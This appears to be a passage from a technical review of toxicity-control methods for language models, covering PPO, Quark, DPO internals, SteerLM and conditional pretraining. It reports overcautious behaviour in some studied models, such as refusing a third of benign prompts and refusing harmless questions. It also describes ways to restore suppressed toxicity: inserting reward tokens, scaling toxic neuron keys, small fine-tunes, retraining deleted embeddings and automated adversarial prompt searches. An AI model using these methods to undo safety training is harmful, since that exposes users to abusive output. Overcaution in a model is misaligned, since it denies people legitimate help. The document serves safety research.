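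$$p_0(y)^{1-w}\,p^*(y)^{w} \;\propto\; p_0(y)\,e^{w\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

Mixing the base and trained models, with weight w on the trained one, gives the ideal result for a penalty of β/w. Setting w to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained one. In the earlier worked example with β = 0.2, setting w to 0.36 gives the distribution for β = 0.55 and raises the probability of the toxic continuation from 0.001 to 0.013. The formula is exact for whole texts, but software would have to run both models and mix them one token at a time, which only approximates it.

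Another option is to combine the parameters of different models. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes training one model towards a quality such as helpfulness and another away from it. The difference between their parameters is a vector that developers can add to a model in larger or smaller amounts. The method normally uses DPO. With PPO, the vectors balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better but tended to make the model too cautious.

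The PPO vectors were also much less stable. Across three random seeds on Llama-3.1-8B, the helpfulness vectors from DPO had an average cosine similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.257 for PPO (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The PPO models trained towards helpfulness had a similarity of 0.925 and those trained away from it 0.874, so subtracting one from the other probably cancelled most of what the runs shared and left the noise. A control built from PPO vectors could therefore behave differently each time a developer retrained it.

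### Deleting the low-reward tokens

If a developer publishes the weights of a Quark model, anyone can put r₁ before a prompt. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the embeddings of the low-reward tokens before release. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and nobody can use the token directly without it. They acknowledge that this "doesn't fully mitigate undesirable behavior" but expect it to make toxic text rarer, because toxicity follows the tokens so closely. They report no experiment with deletion.

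An embedding in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers, so deleting four embeddings removes only 5,120 of the model's 774 million parameters. The weights trained to produce insults after r₁ remain. Someone with a set of toxic examples could probably train a replacement embedding without changing any other weights. A hostile prompt may also bring out some of the same behaviour without a reward token.

Deleting the labels would not work for ALT, because they consist of ordinary words that the model needs for other purposes. ALT also adds a new separator token between the label and the prompt, but this can't be deleted either, because the "nontoxic" label needs it too. A company that runs the model on its own servers has an easier task, because it can insert the best label itself and filter reward tokens or separators out of users' text.

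Lu and colleagues consider the added risk small because malicious users can already adapt language models to harmful purposes. This argument is convincing for GPT-2 Large, whose unmodified version is public and readily writes toxic text, but less so when the developer has kept the base model private.

### What preference training leaves in the weights

Quark retains the ability to produce toxic text, but this isn't a clear disadvantage compared with PPO, which in theory retains it too, because a bounded reward with a KL penalty can make toxic text rare but not impossible. Studies of the internals of trained models also suggest that the ability survives training, but most of them examined DPO rather than PPO.

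Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. They concentrated on the model's MLP blocks, which update its internal state x with a sum of the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

Each key vector $k_i$ determines when a neuron becomes active, and the neuron then adds its value vector $v_i$ to the model's internal state. Some value vectors make swear words and insults more probable. To find them, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states for toxic and non-toxic comments, then looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weights. Subtracting one such vector during generation lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity.

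DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but left the toxic vectors almost unchanged. Many small changes elsewhere in the model shifted its internal state so that it matched the toxic keys less well. For example, if the match x·k between the internal state x and a key k falls from 2 to 0.2, the neuron adds much less of its value vector v, although k and v are the same. Multiplying k by 10 brings the match back to 2. Lee and colleagues multiplied seven toxic keys by 10, and the score rose to 0.458, with perplexity almost unchanged.

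"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms" concludes that DPO bypasses the model's toxic ability without removing it. The toxic vectors clearly survived, but the toxicity score of 0.458 after multiplying their keys is weaker evidence that the old behaviour returned. Multiplying the same keys might also make the original GPT-2 more toxic, and the comparison doesn't include that test, so some of the increase may come from the stronger keys themselves.

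Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that the ability remains but dispute how DPO suppresses it. In four pre-DPO models, they set the activations of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO. If a few toxic neurons were responsible, changing those alone should have reproduced most of the reduction in toxicity. The table shows average toxicity scores from the Detoxify classifier.

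| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four neuron groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, with the largest share in GPT-2 Medium, the model Lee and colleagues studied. Most of the reduction comes from small shifts across the whole network. DPO slightly reduces the activation of neurons that promote toxicity and slightly increases the activation of those that counter it. Yang and colleagues divide both kinds by whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO, which gives the four groups in the last column. In two models, changing these groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did. The groups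 leave out the 42% to 48% of neurons that DPO had shifted towards toxicity, which helps explain the larger reduction.

They describe the harmful abilities as "thinly masked" and suspect that small disruptions almost anywhere in the network could bring them back. Fine-tuning is one such disruption. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) tested whether toxicity returns after training on 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones, and found that methods such as DPO were easy to undo.

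An alternative, REPO, trains a small classifier to tell toxic from clean text using the language model's internal state at each token, and trains the language model to make those states indistinguishable. A KL term keeps the model's predictions on clean text close to the original model's. In GPT-2 Small, REPO reduced toxicity on the kind of text used for training to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO, and it better resisted attempts to restore the toxic behaviour. The evidence comes from models of up to 2 billion parameters. Toxicity may also be harder to erase than facts. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor results from adapting a method for erasing hazardous knowledge, and attributes them to toxicity being spread over many layers.

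There is little direct evidence for PPO. In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, a small student project, Anand and Getzen (2024) used PPO to make GPT-2 write more positive text. They found that training barely changed the parameters, that vectors for negative words remained, and that strengthening these vectors undid much of the training. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's KL penalty causes this pattern by discouraging large changes. PPO has the same kind of penalty and also clips its updates, so a PPO model trained against toxicity probably keeps its toxic ability too. But DPO learns from fixed pairs and PPO from its own samples, so the details may differ. Yang and colleagues leave models trained with RLHF to future work.

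Small parameter changes are also a poor measure of a model's safety. Quark's parameters may change just as little, and none of these studies looked at a Quark model. A better measure is how easily the toxic behaviour returns, and a fair test would be to fine-tune a PPO model and a Quark model on the same ten toxic examples. The closest recent result concerns GRPO and general misalignment, not toxicity. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), GRPO reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 3.15%, but the rate later rose to 6.28% in a test of how well the suppression lasted.

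Both methods therefore probably leave the model able to produce toxic text, but Quark makes this text much easier to elicit. Anyone who can insert r₁ can make a Quark model produce it, while a PPO model requires a well-chosen prompt, changes to its activations or more training.

### Control by plain instructions

GPT-2 cannot reliably follow a request to be polite, so users cannot control the PPO models in the toxicity comparisons with written instructions, as they can with larger RLHF models. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models of 2022 from GPT-3, using PPO and a reward learned from people's preferences between answers. The researchers tested the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, on RealToxicityPrompts in three ways.

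| Instruction | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Be safe and respectful | less toxic |
| None | about equally toxic |
| Be toxic | much more toxic |

Human raters confirmed the first two results on 1,729 prompts. Training had made the model better at following instructions about toxicity without making it less toxic by default. This is because the reward reflected raters' judgments, and during training OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. PPO with a toxicity classifier as the reward would push the model towards non-toxic text regardless of the instruction.

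A third model, trained only to imitate human-written answers, was the least toxic. But raters liked its text least and found that it followed the prompts least well, perhaps because its answers were very short or degenerate.

Newer models seem less likely to become toxic on request. *DLM-SWAI* (2026) tested instruction-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. These models were hard to make toxic with any steering method, though plain prompting came closest. Steering them towards clean text worked much better.

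Instructions are also an imprecise way to suit individual users. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods of adjusting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a particular person without retraining. The study used a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and scored texts with Perspective on six attributes, including insult, profanity and threat. The error was the average difference between the scores of the model's answer and those of the answer the person had liked best.

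The best method put a safety instruction and a few examples before the prompt, chosen for the kind of toxicity the person seemed most sensitive to. It reduced the error by 47%, compared with 28% to 35% for the other methods. But it was among the worst at making the largest changes where that person was most sensitive, so much of its success came from making the text safer for everyone. It also scored lowest on a test of academic knowledge. Methods that adjusted the model's internal state or token probabilities, or chose among several finished answers, were mostly better targeted.

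The sensitivity profiles are rough. Diaconescu and colleagues average the toxicity of all the answers a person rated, giving more weight to those the person disliked, so someone who happened to see many toxic answers gets a high sensitivity score even if they rated every answer the same. This makes the personalisation results less certain than the overall reductions in toxicity.

### Conditioning on several attributes at once

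A request such as "blunt but not insulting" requires control over more than toxicity alone. Lu and colleagues mention control of several rewards as a possible extension of Quark, and SteerLM conditions on several attributes by design. In SteerLM, Dong and colleagues first train a model on human ratings to predict attributes of an answer, such as quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity. This model labels a large set of existing conversations, and the language model learns to write each answer given its labels. The user then chooses the attribute values at generation time. *HelpSteer* (2023) applies the method to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and sets toxicity, humour and creativity to 0.

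NVIDIA reports that a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 655.75 on the Vicuna benchmark, an automatic test of general answer quality, while a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with RLHF scored 612.75. The models differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, and the benchmark doesn't measure toxicity.

The original method also has no step that checks whether an answer has the requested attributes. *HelpSteer2* (2024) introduces a second version to correct this. The first SteerLM model writes several answers to each prompt, and the attribute model estimates how well each one fits the request. A KL loss then moves the language model towards the distribution of answers that Bayes' rule gives for the requested values.

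SteerLM did poorly when Abadal Lloret and colleagues compared it with ALT on dialogue. Their SteerLM model, which was trained on numerical labels, became less harmful by refusing questions or giving unrelated answers, which made it less helpful. For example, it told someone who wanted to play a prank with a shampoo bottle that "your sister is not actually a person who is living in the world". Its perplexity also rose far above the starting model's, while ALT's stayed close to it.

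This is weak evidence against SteerLM as originally designed, because the comparison used GPT-3.5 for the labels instead of a trained attribute model, and trained the model repeatedly on its own answers instead of mainly on existing conversations. Every harmful answer also got a helpfulness score of 0, so the training data had no answer labeled both harmful and helpful, and a user could not expect to set the two values independently.

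Rewards-in-Context (2024) also conditions on several rewards and lets users change the balance between them after training. All such methods need examples of the combinations that users will request, and these quickly become rare as attributes are added. If three attributes are independent, only 1 answer in 125 is in the best fifth for all three. If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, as they do for many dangerous questions, fewer answers score highly on both than if the two were independent.

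## Conditioning from the start of pretraining

Quark, ALT and SteerLM introduce their labels after pretraining. Developers can also put labels in the pretraining text, because the language-modelling loss only needs text to predict. A network with random parameters can learn from labelled text as easily as from unlabelled text.

PPO cannot start from a random network because it learns from text that the model writes, and an untrained model picks tokens almost at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance that it writes any particular 20-token sentence is about $10^{-94}$, so PPO would never find a sensible continuation to reinforce. Random word pieces would probably score as non-toxic, so a toxicity reward might not even reveal the problem. The KL penalty also requires a base model for the trained model to stay close to. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) does use a judge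 model during pretraining to promote better and safer continuations, but it continues the pretraining of an existing 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model. It suggests that applying the method earlier could produce much larger gains.

### Labelling every sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran the main experiment on conditional pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They took 1.95 million documents (3.32 billion tokens) from the Pile, an open collection of text. They split the documents into sentences, scored each sentence with Detoxify, and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. They then trained a network the size of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from random weights.

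The model learns to predict the labels as well as the text. For a document with sentences $x^1,\dots,x^n$ and labels $c^1,\dots,c^n$, training maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p_\theta(c^i\mid \text{earlier text}) + \log p_\theta(x^i\mid c^i,\ \text{earlier text})\Big].$$

The first term trains the model to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad, and the second trains it to write a sentence that fits the label. Quark has only the second term. During generation, the software puts the good token first, then sets the probability of both labels to zero so the model can't switch to "bad" partway through.

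Labelling individual sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, which is consistent with ATCON's weak results. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's handling of ordinary text.

Only very clean text got the good token. The paper lists a threshold of 0.00056, apparently a toxicity score, so even a sentence that scores 0.01 gets the bad token. The bad token therefore covers a great deal of harmless text as well as toxic text.

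Korbak and colleagues compared conditioning with four other ways of using the same scores:

- Filtering drops documents whose average score is too poor and repeats the remaining ones until the model has seen the same number of tokens.
- Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss on good sentences. On bad ones it maximises $\log(1-p)$ for each token, where p is the token's probability, which pushes the probability down.
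- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's log-probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where R is the reward.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting a predicted reward from R, much as PPO does with its value network.

The last two are forms of reinforcement learning, but they train on existing text, so they can also start from a randomly initialized model. They reduced toxicity only slightly. In the toxicity runs, R was minus the toxicity score and β was 1, so the weight for reward-weighted regression ranged from 1 for a clean sentence to $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$ for the most toxic one. The model still learned to imitate insults, though somewhat less strongly than other text. A smaller β would have widened the gap between the weights.

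### Toxicity, language skills and diversity

To measure toxicity, Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional pretraining, a reduction of 92%. Toxicity was still falling at the end of training, so more labelled text might have lowered it further.

These are averages over all texts, so they are not comparable with the expected maximum toxicity in the PPO and Quark experiments. They also depend on a small number of toxic texts. If toxic texts score about 0.9 and clean ones about 0.0005, the two averages correspond to roughly 62 and 3 toxic texts among the 4,096. The reduction is clearly real, but its size is uncertain. Detoxify also supplied both the labels and the test scores.

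Conditioning did little harm to language ability. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the conditioned model did slightly better than the ordinary one. After further training on GLUE, a set of text classification tasks, it came closer to the ordinary model's performance than any alternative did. It also had the best combination of low toxicity and low KL(GPT-3 ‖ model), which Korbak and colleagues used as a rough measure of general ability. But when they used the same method to make Python code follow a style guide, the model became worse at solving programming problems.

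None of the methods caused a collapse in variety, but the conditioned model's word choice was somewhat less varied. Korbak and colleagues measured this by the entropy of single words over 2,048 texts, which, unlike distinct-n, can detect a model that reuses the same vocabulary in different texts. Within a single text, the conditioned model repeated words about as often as the ordinary one. Models trained with unlikelihood or either of the two weighted losses had normal variety overall but slightly more repetition within a text.

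### Adversarial prompts

Unprompted text is an easy test for a detoxified model, so Korbak and colleagues also used InstructGPT to search for prompts that would make each model produce toxic text. The search began with difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and ran for ten rounds. In each round, the software scored every new prompt by the average toxicity of 512 continuations, drew four prompts from the pool, favoring those with higher scores, and used InstructGPT to write similar ones. A prompt scoring 0.5 was about seven times as likely to be drawn as one scoring 0.3.

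After ten rounds, the conditioned model was still much less toxic than the ordinary one, by up to a factor of ten. Unlikelihood training was the most robust by a wide margin, and it also did well on a fixed set of difficult prompts. However, it hurt language ability, and accuracy on LAMBADA was very low. The strict threshold may explain both results. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every token in a sentence labelled bad, including "the" and "and", and many of those sentences were probably harmless.

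For every method, toxicity rose from round to round without levelling off. A more persistent attacker would presumably have found prompts that produced even more toxic text, so the low average for unprompted text is weak evidence of how a model behaves under attack.

### Late labels and the missing PPO result

Korbak and colleagues then tested whether the labels would work as well if introduced later. They took the ordinary model after 50% or 90% of its pretraining and trained it on labelled text for the remaining 1.66 billion or roughly 300 million tokens. Both versions were more toxic than the model trained with labels from the start, especially the one with the shorter labelled run. They report toxicity only as curves, but give figures for a parallel experiment on personal information, in which the models leaked 0.0013 detected items per character with labels throughout, 0.0018 with the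 longer late run and 0.0023 with the shorter one.

The models that started late also saw fewer labels, so the experiment does not separate the effects of timing and label quantity. They were also at a disadvantage because adding new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary made the model worse for about the first 100 million tokens of training, a third of the shorter run. The late models learned only from web text, not from their own continuations as models trained with Quark do.

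For a comparison with PPO, the paper's most important omission is its reinforcement learning results. Korbak and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the ordinary model using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they explain in a footnote that they left the results out because they were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The paper gives no scores or settings for these runs. Its claim that conditional pretraining beats "finetuning with feedback" therefore refers to supervised fine-tuning, and it includes no results for PPO.

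The footnote is weak evidence against PPO, because PPO is sensitive to its settings and it sharply reduced toxicity in the experiments with GPT-2 Large. A well-tuned PPO run might have narrowed or closed the gap.

### Labels in larger models

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA tested a similar idea on models up to 67 times as large. They cut their training text into 2,000-token samples and scored each with Perspective. Their best method, INST, put a label such as "This is a non-toxic post" before most samples that scored below 0.1, and a corresponding toxic label before most that scored 0.5 or more. About 65% of the samples had no label. The largest model had 8.3 billion parameters and trained on 150 million samples, or about 300 billion tokens.

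| Pretraining of the 8.3-billion-parameter model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Average accuracy on five language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.43 | 0.35 | 64.9% |
| Toxic samples replaced with clean ones | 0.39 | 0.28 | 64.8% |
| INST, no label at generation | 0.41 | 0.30 | 65.3% |
| INST, non-toxic label at generation | 0.28 | 0.11 | – |

Most of the reduction in toxicity came from using the label at generation time. Without it, the labelled model was slightly more toxic than the filtered one. The toxicity probability fell by 69% with the label, compared with 60% and 64% for models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The method therefore doesn't seem to become less effective as models grow, at least up to this size.

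INST also did far better than ATCON, although its labels covered long passages too. One likely reason is that INST had many more toxic examples, with about 5.6 million samples labelled toxic in its larger runs compared with perhaps 3,000 documents in ATCON. The clean label was also more informative, because INST gave it only to samples with very low scores. Labelling more of the clean samples also helped. In the smallest model trained on 150 million samples, the toxicity probability fell from 0.25 to 0.14 as the share of the data labelled clean rose from 4% to 31%.

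Prabhumoye and colleagues found that labeling each sample with its score to two decimal places reduced toxicity much less than using one of two fixed numbers. Each exact score is rare, like the free-form comments in ALT, so the model sees few examples of what it means.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later replicated the method on a model with about a billion parameters, with less encouraging results. On a scale of 100, toxicity fell only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, but from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen, whose prompts concern minorities. The replication's training set was more than ten times smaller, which may have left too few labelled toxic examples.

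Google's PaLM 2, a large commercial model from 2023, also had toxicity control tokens. According to Korbak and colleagues, it achieved good results even though only a fraction of its pretraining data had the tokens. But *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training corpus, points out that the PaLM 2 report gives neither the length of text that Google scored nor the toxicity threshold. Other researchers cannot reproduce the method or tell how much the tokens contributed.

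### Safety Pretraining and its harmfulness tag

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined a harmfulness tag with several other changes to the data. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 600 billion tokens, inserting the tag at a random 5% of positions in unsafe passages and never in safe text.

The tag works differently from Quark's reward tokens. The software never puts it before a prompt. Instead, it keeps several candidate continuations at once, checks how likely the model is to write the tag next after each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. If the model has learned the pattern perfectly, then

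$$P(\text{tag next}\mid \text{text}) = 0.05 \times P(\text{unsafe}\mid \text{text}).$$

A tag probability of 0.04 would mean an 80% chance that the passage is unsafe. The model thus contains its own classifier, and the search uses it much as GeDi uses a separate one. However, the search only compares candidates with each other, so it keeps half of them even if all are harmful and needlessly discards half if all are harmless.

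Maini and colleagues tested whether the models complied with harmful requests, which is a different problem from insults that a model produces without being asked. They first gave every model supervised safety training, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics to see whether the safety training lasted.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
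| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these plus the tag and the filtered search | 8.4% |

Adding the tag and the search therefore more than halved the rate reached with the other changes alone. Maini and colleagues also compared adding tags in pretraining with adding them only during instruction tuning. They report rates of about 8% and 30%, respectively, and conclude that tags have to be added early. But the 8% model apparently also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, which had brought the rate down to 20% without any tag, so the timing of the tag probably explains only part of the difference.

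All the post-training was supervised, with no reinforcement learning. The finished model may also be too cautious. Maini and colleagues saw no extra refusals on their main test, but in tests by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026), the model refused 33.2% of benign prompts, about twice the rate of their own models.

### Keeping or filtering toxic text

Conditional pretraining keeps toxic text in the training data and labels it, whereas filtering removes it. Filtering makes a base model less toxic, as the NVIDIA results show, but *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that the models trained on heavily filtered data, which wrote the least toxic text, were also the worst at recognising toxicity.

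Li and colleagues tested whether pretraining on toxic text makes a model easier to detoxify later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered web corpus, plus enough text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried to detoxify the models with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity during generation. The table shows toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and language-modelling loss on web text.

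| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 2.60 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 2.68 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 2.71 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 2.72 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 2.88 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model with 4chan data started out half again as toxic as the clean one and ended up less than half as toxic after DPO, with almost the same loss. The steering results are less convincing, because steering damaged the 4chan model more. Medium steering of that model and strong steering of the clean one gave nearly the same toxicity and loss.

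Li and colleagues' explanation is that if toxic text is rare, the model may represent toxicity in directions that it also uses for other concepts, so suppressing toxicity damages those concepts too. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity from the internal activations slightly more accurately in the model with 25% 4chan data, by about one percentage point on average. More 4chan data did not always help, since toxicity after DPO was higher with 20% 4chan data than with 10%.

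The high failure rate of the model that Maini and colleagues trained only on safe documents supports the same conclusion. These results favour labelling over filtering when developers plan to train the model further, although neither experiment used PPO and both models were small. If a model will be deployed without further training or labels, filtering is still safer, because unlabelled toxic text makes the base model worse.

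### Annotated pretraining data in 2026

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the data from *Safety Pretraining* to study timing. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the tags, refusals and rewritten text at the start, after 20% or after 60% of training, and used only safe text before that point.

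The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With the search that uses the tag, starting early was generally best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag means. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining often produced the safest model. A model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe before instruction tuning. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models with an earlier start were also trained on more of the special data. They applied supervised training afterwards, but no reinforcement learning.

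Minder and colleagues replaced short labels with written comments. A language model read a document up to a random point and wrote a reflection on it in the voice of an assistant with a fixed set of values. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and were added to about 10% of the documents, split evenly by token count between harmful and benign ones. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens.

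Their comparison separates timing from quantity better than the earlier experiments. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same reflections near the end. The early版 model chose the safer action in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points more often. The late model was as good or slightly better at resisting attempts to obtain harmful answers. If avoiding toxic text is more like refusing a harmful request than like weighing values, labels may not be needed from the very start. The poor results of late labels in 2023 may then be due more to their small number than to their timing.

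In either case, further training on chemistry weakened the resistance to harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on one test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, with no clear advantage for early reflections. Mixing in one safety example from the original post-training for every twenty chemistry examples brought the share back to about 2%. Minder and colleagues used only supervised post-training, and they say it is an open problem whether the effects survive reinforcement learning.

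### Reinforcement learning after labelled pretraining

Labels and PPO need not be alternatives. Developers could pretrain with labels, put the good token before every prompt, and run PPO from there. The reference model in the KL penalty would then be the conditioned base model, and the ideal result would be

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y\mid \text{good})\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

In the earlier example, three continuations have rewards of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10, and the base model writes the toxic one 5% of the time. Suppose the good token reduces this to 0.5% and adds the difference to the clean continuation. With a strong penalty (β = 0.55), PPO would lower the toxic share from 5% to 1.3% without labels, and from 0.5% to 0.12% with them. Labels would therefore reduce the chance of at least one toxic text among 25 from 27% to 3%. To make toxic text as rare without labels, PPO would need a much weaker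 penalty, around β = 0.2, and would move further from its reference model.

PPO could in turn correct toxic behaviour that the pretraining labels miss, because those labels are assigned to sentences other people wrote. It samples the model's own text, much as Quark does, and penalises the insults that still appear. PPO could also use a reward based on human preferences between answers, which cover more than toxicity.

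If the same classifier supplies both the labels and the reward, the benefit is smaller. Polite hostility that gets a good label in pretraining will also earn a high reward, so the reward gives PPO no signal to remove it.

None of the labelled-pretraining experiments with a reported result applied PPO or another reinforcement-learning algorithm afterwards. The closest evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which studied misaligned behaviour rather than toxicity and used no labels. The study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, amounting to about 1% of the data. All models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with the extra documents chose the misaligned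 option in 9% of test questions, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

Changes in pretraining can therefore survive preference training and add to its effect. However, DPO learns from fixed pairs, and a long reinforcement-learning run might erase more of those changes. A direct test would need four models, one for each combination of pretraining with or without labels and later training with or without PPO. A separate classifier would grade their responses to the same prompts.

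### The cost of scoring a whole corpus

PPO needs scores only for the text it samples, whereas conditional pretraining needs them for much or all of the corpus. Korbak and colleagues consider the extra computation small because the classifier can be much smaller than the language model. In their own experiment, however, the classifier, Detoxify, was the same size as the language model, at 124 million parameters. Scoring a token takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so scoring would have added about a third to the computation for one training run. For a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, the same classifier would add only about 0.5%.

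People could not judge billions of sentences, so a classifier has to label them, and its errors limit the result. Suppose 4% of sentences are toxic, and the classifier flags 80% of those and 1% of the clean ones. About 0.8% of the sentences labelled good are then toxic. A model that learned the labels perfectly would write toxic text 0.8% of the time when given the good token, and the same classifier would flag none of it. A stricter threshold lets fewer toxic sentences through but gives the bad label to more harmless ones, including text by and about minorities. Unlike filtering, conditioning still trains the model on those sentences, but the model will seldom write anything like them when given the good token.

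Correcting such errors takes a lot of compute once pretraining has ended. Developers who find a better classifier can repeat a Quark run on GPT-2 Large in about 100 GPU-hours, but replacing the labels throughout pretraining means training the model again. For the models of Tice and colleagues, which are about nine times as large as GPT-2 Large, each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours.
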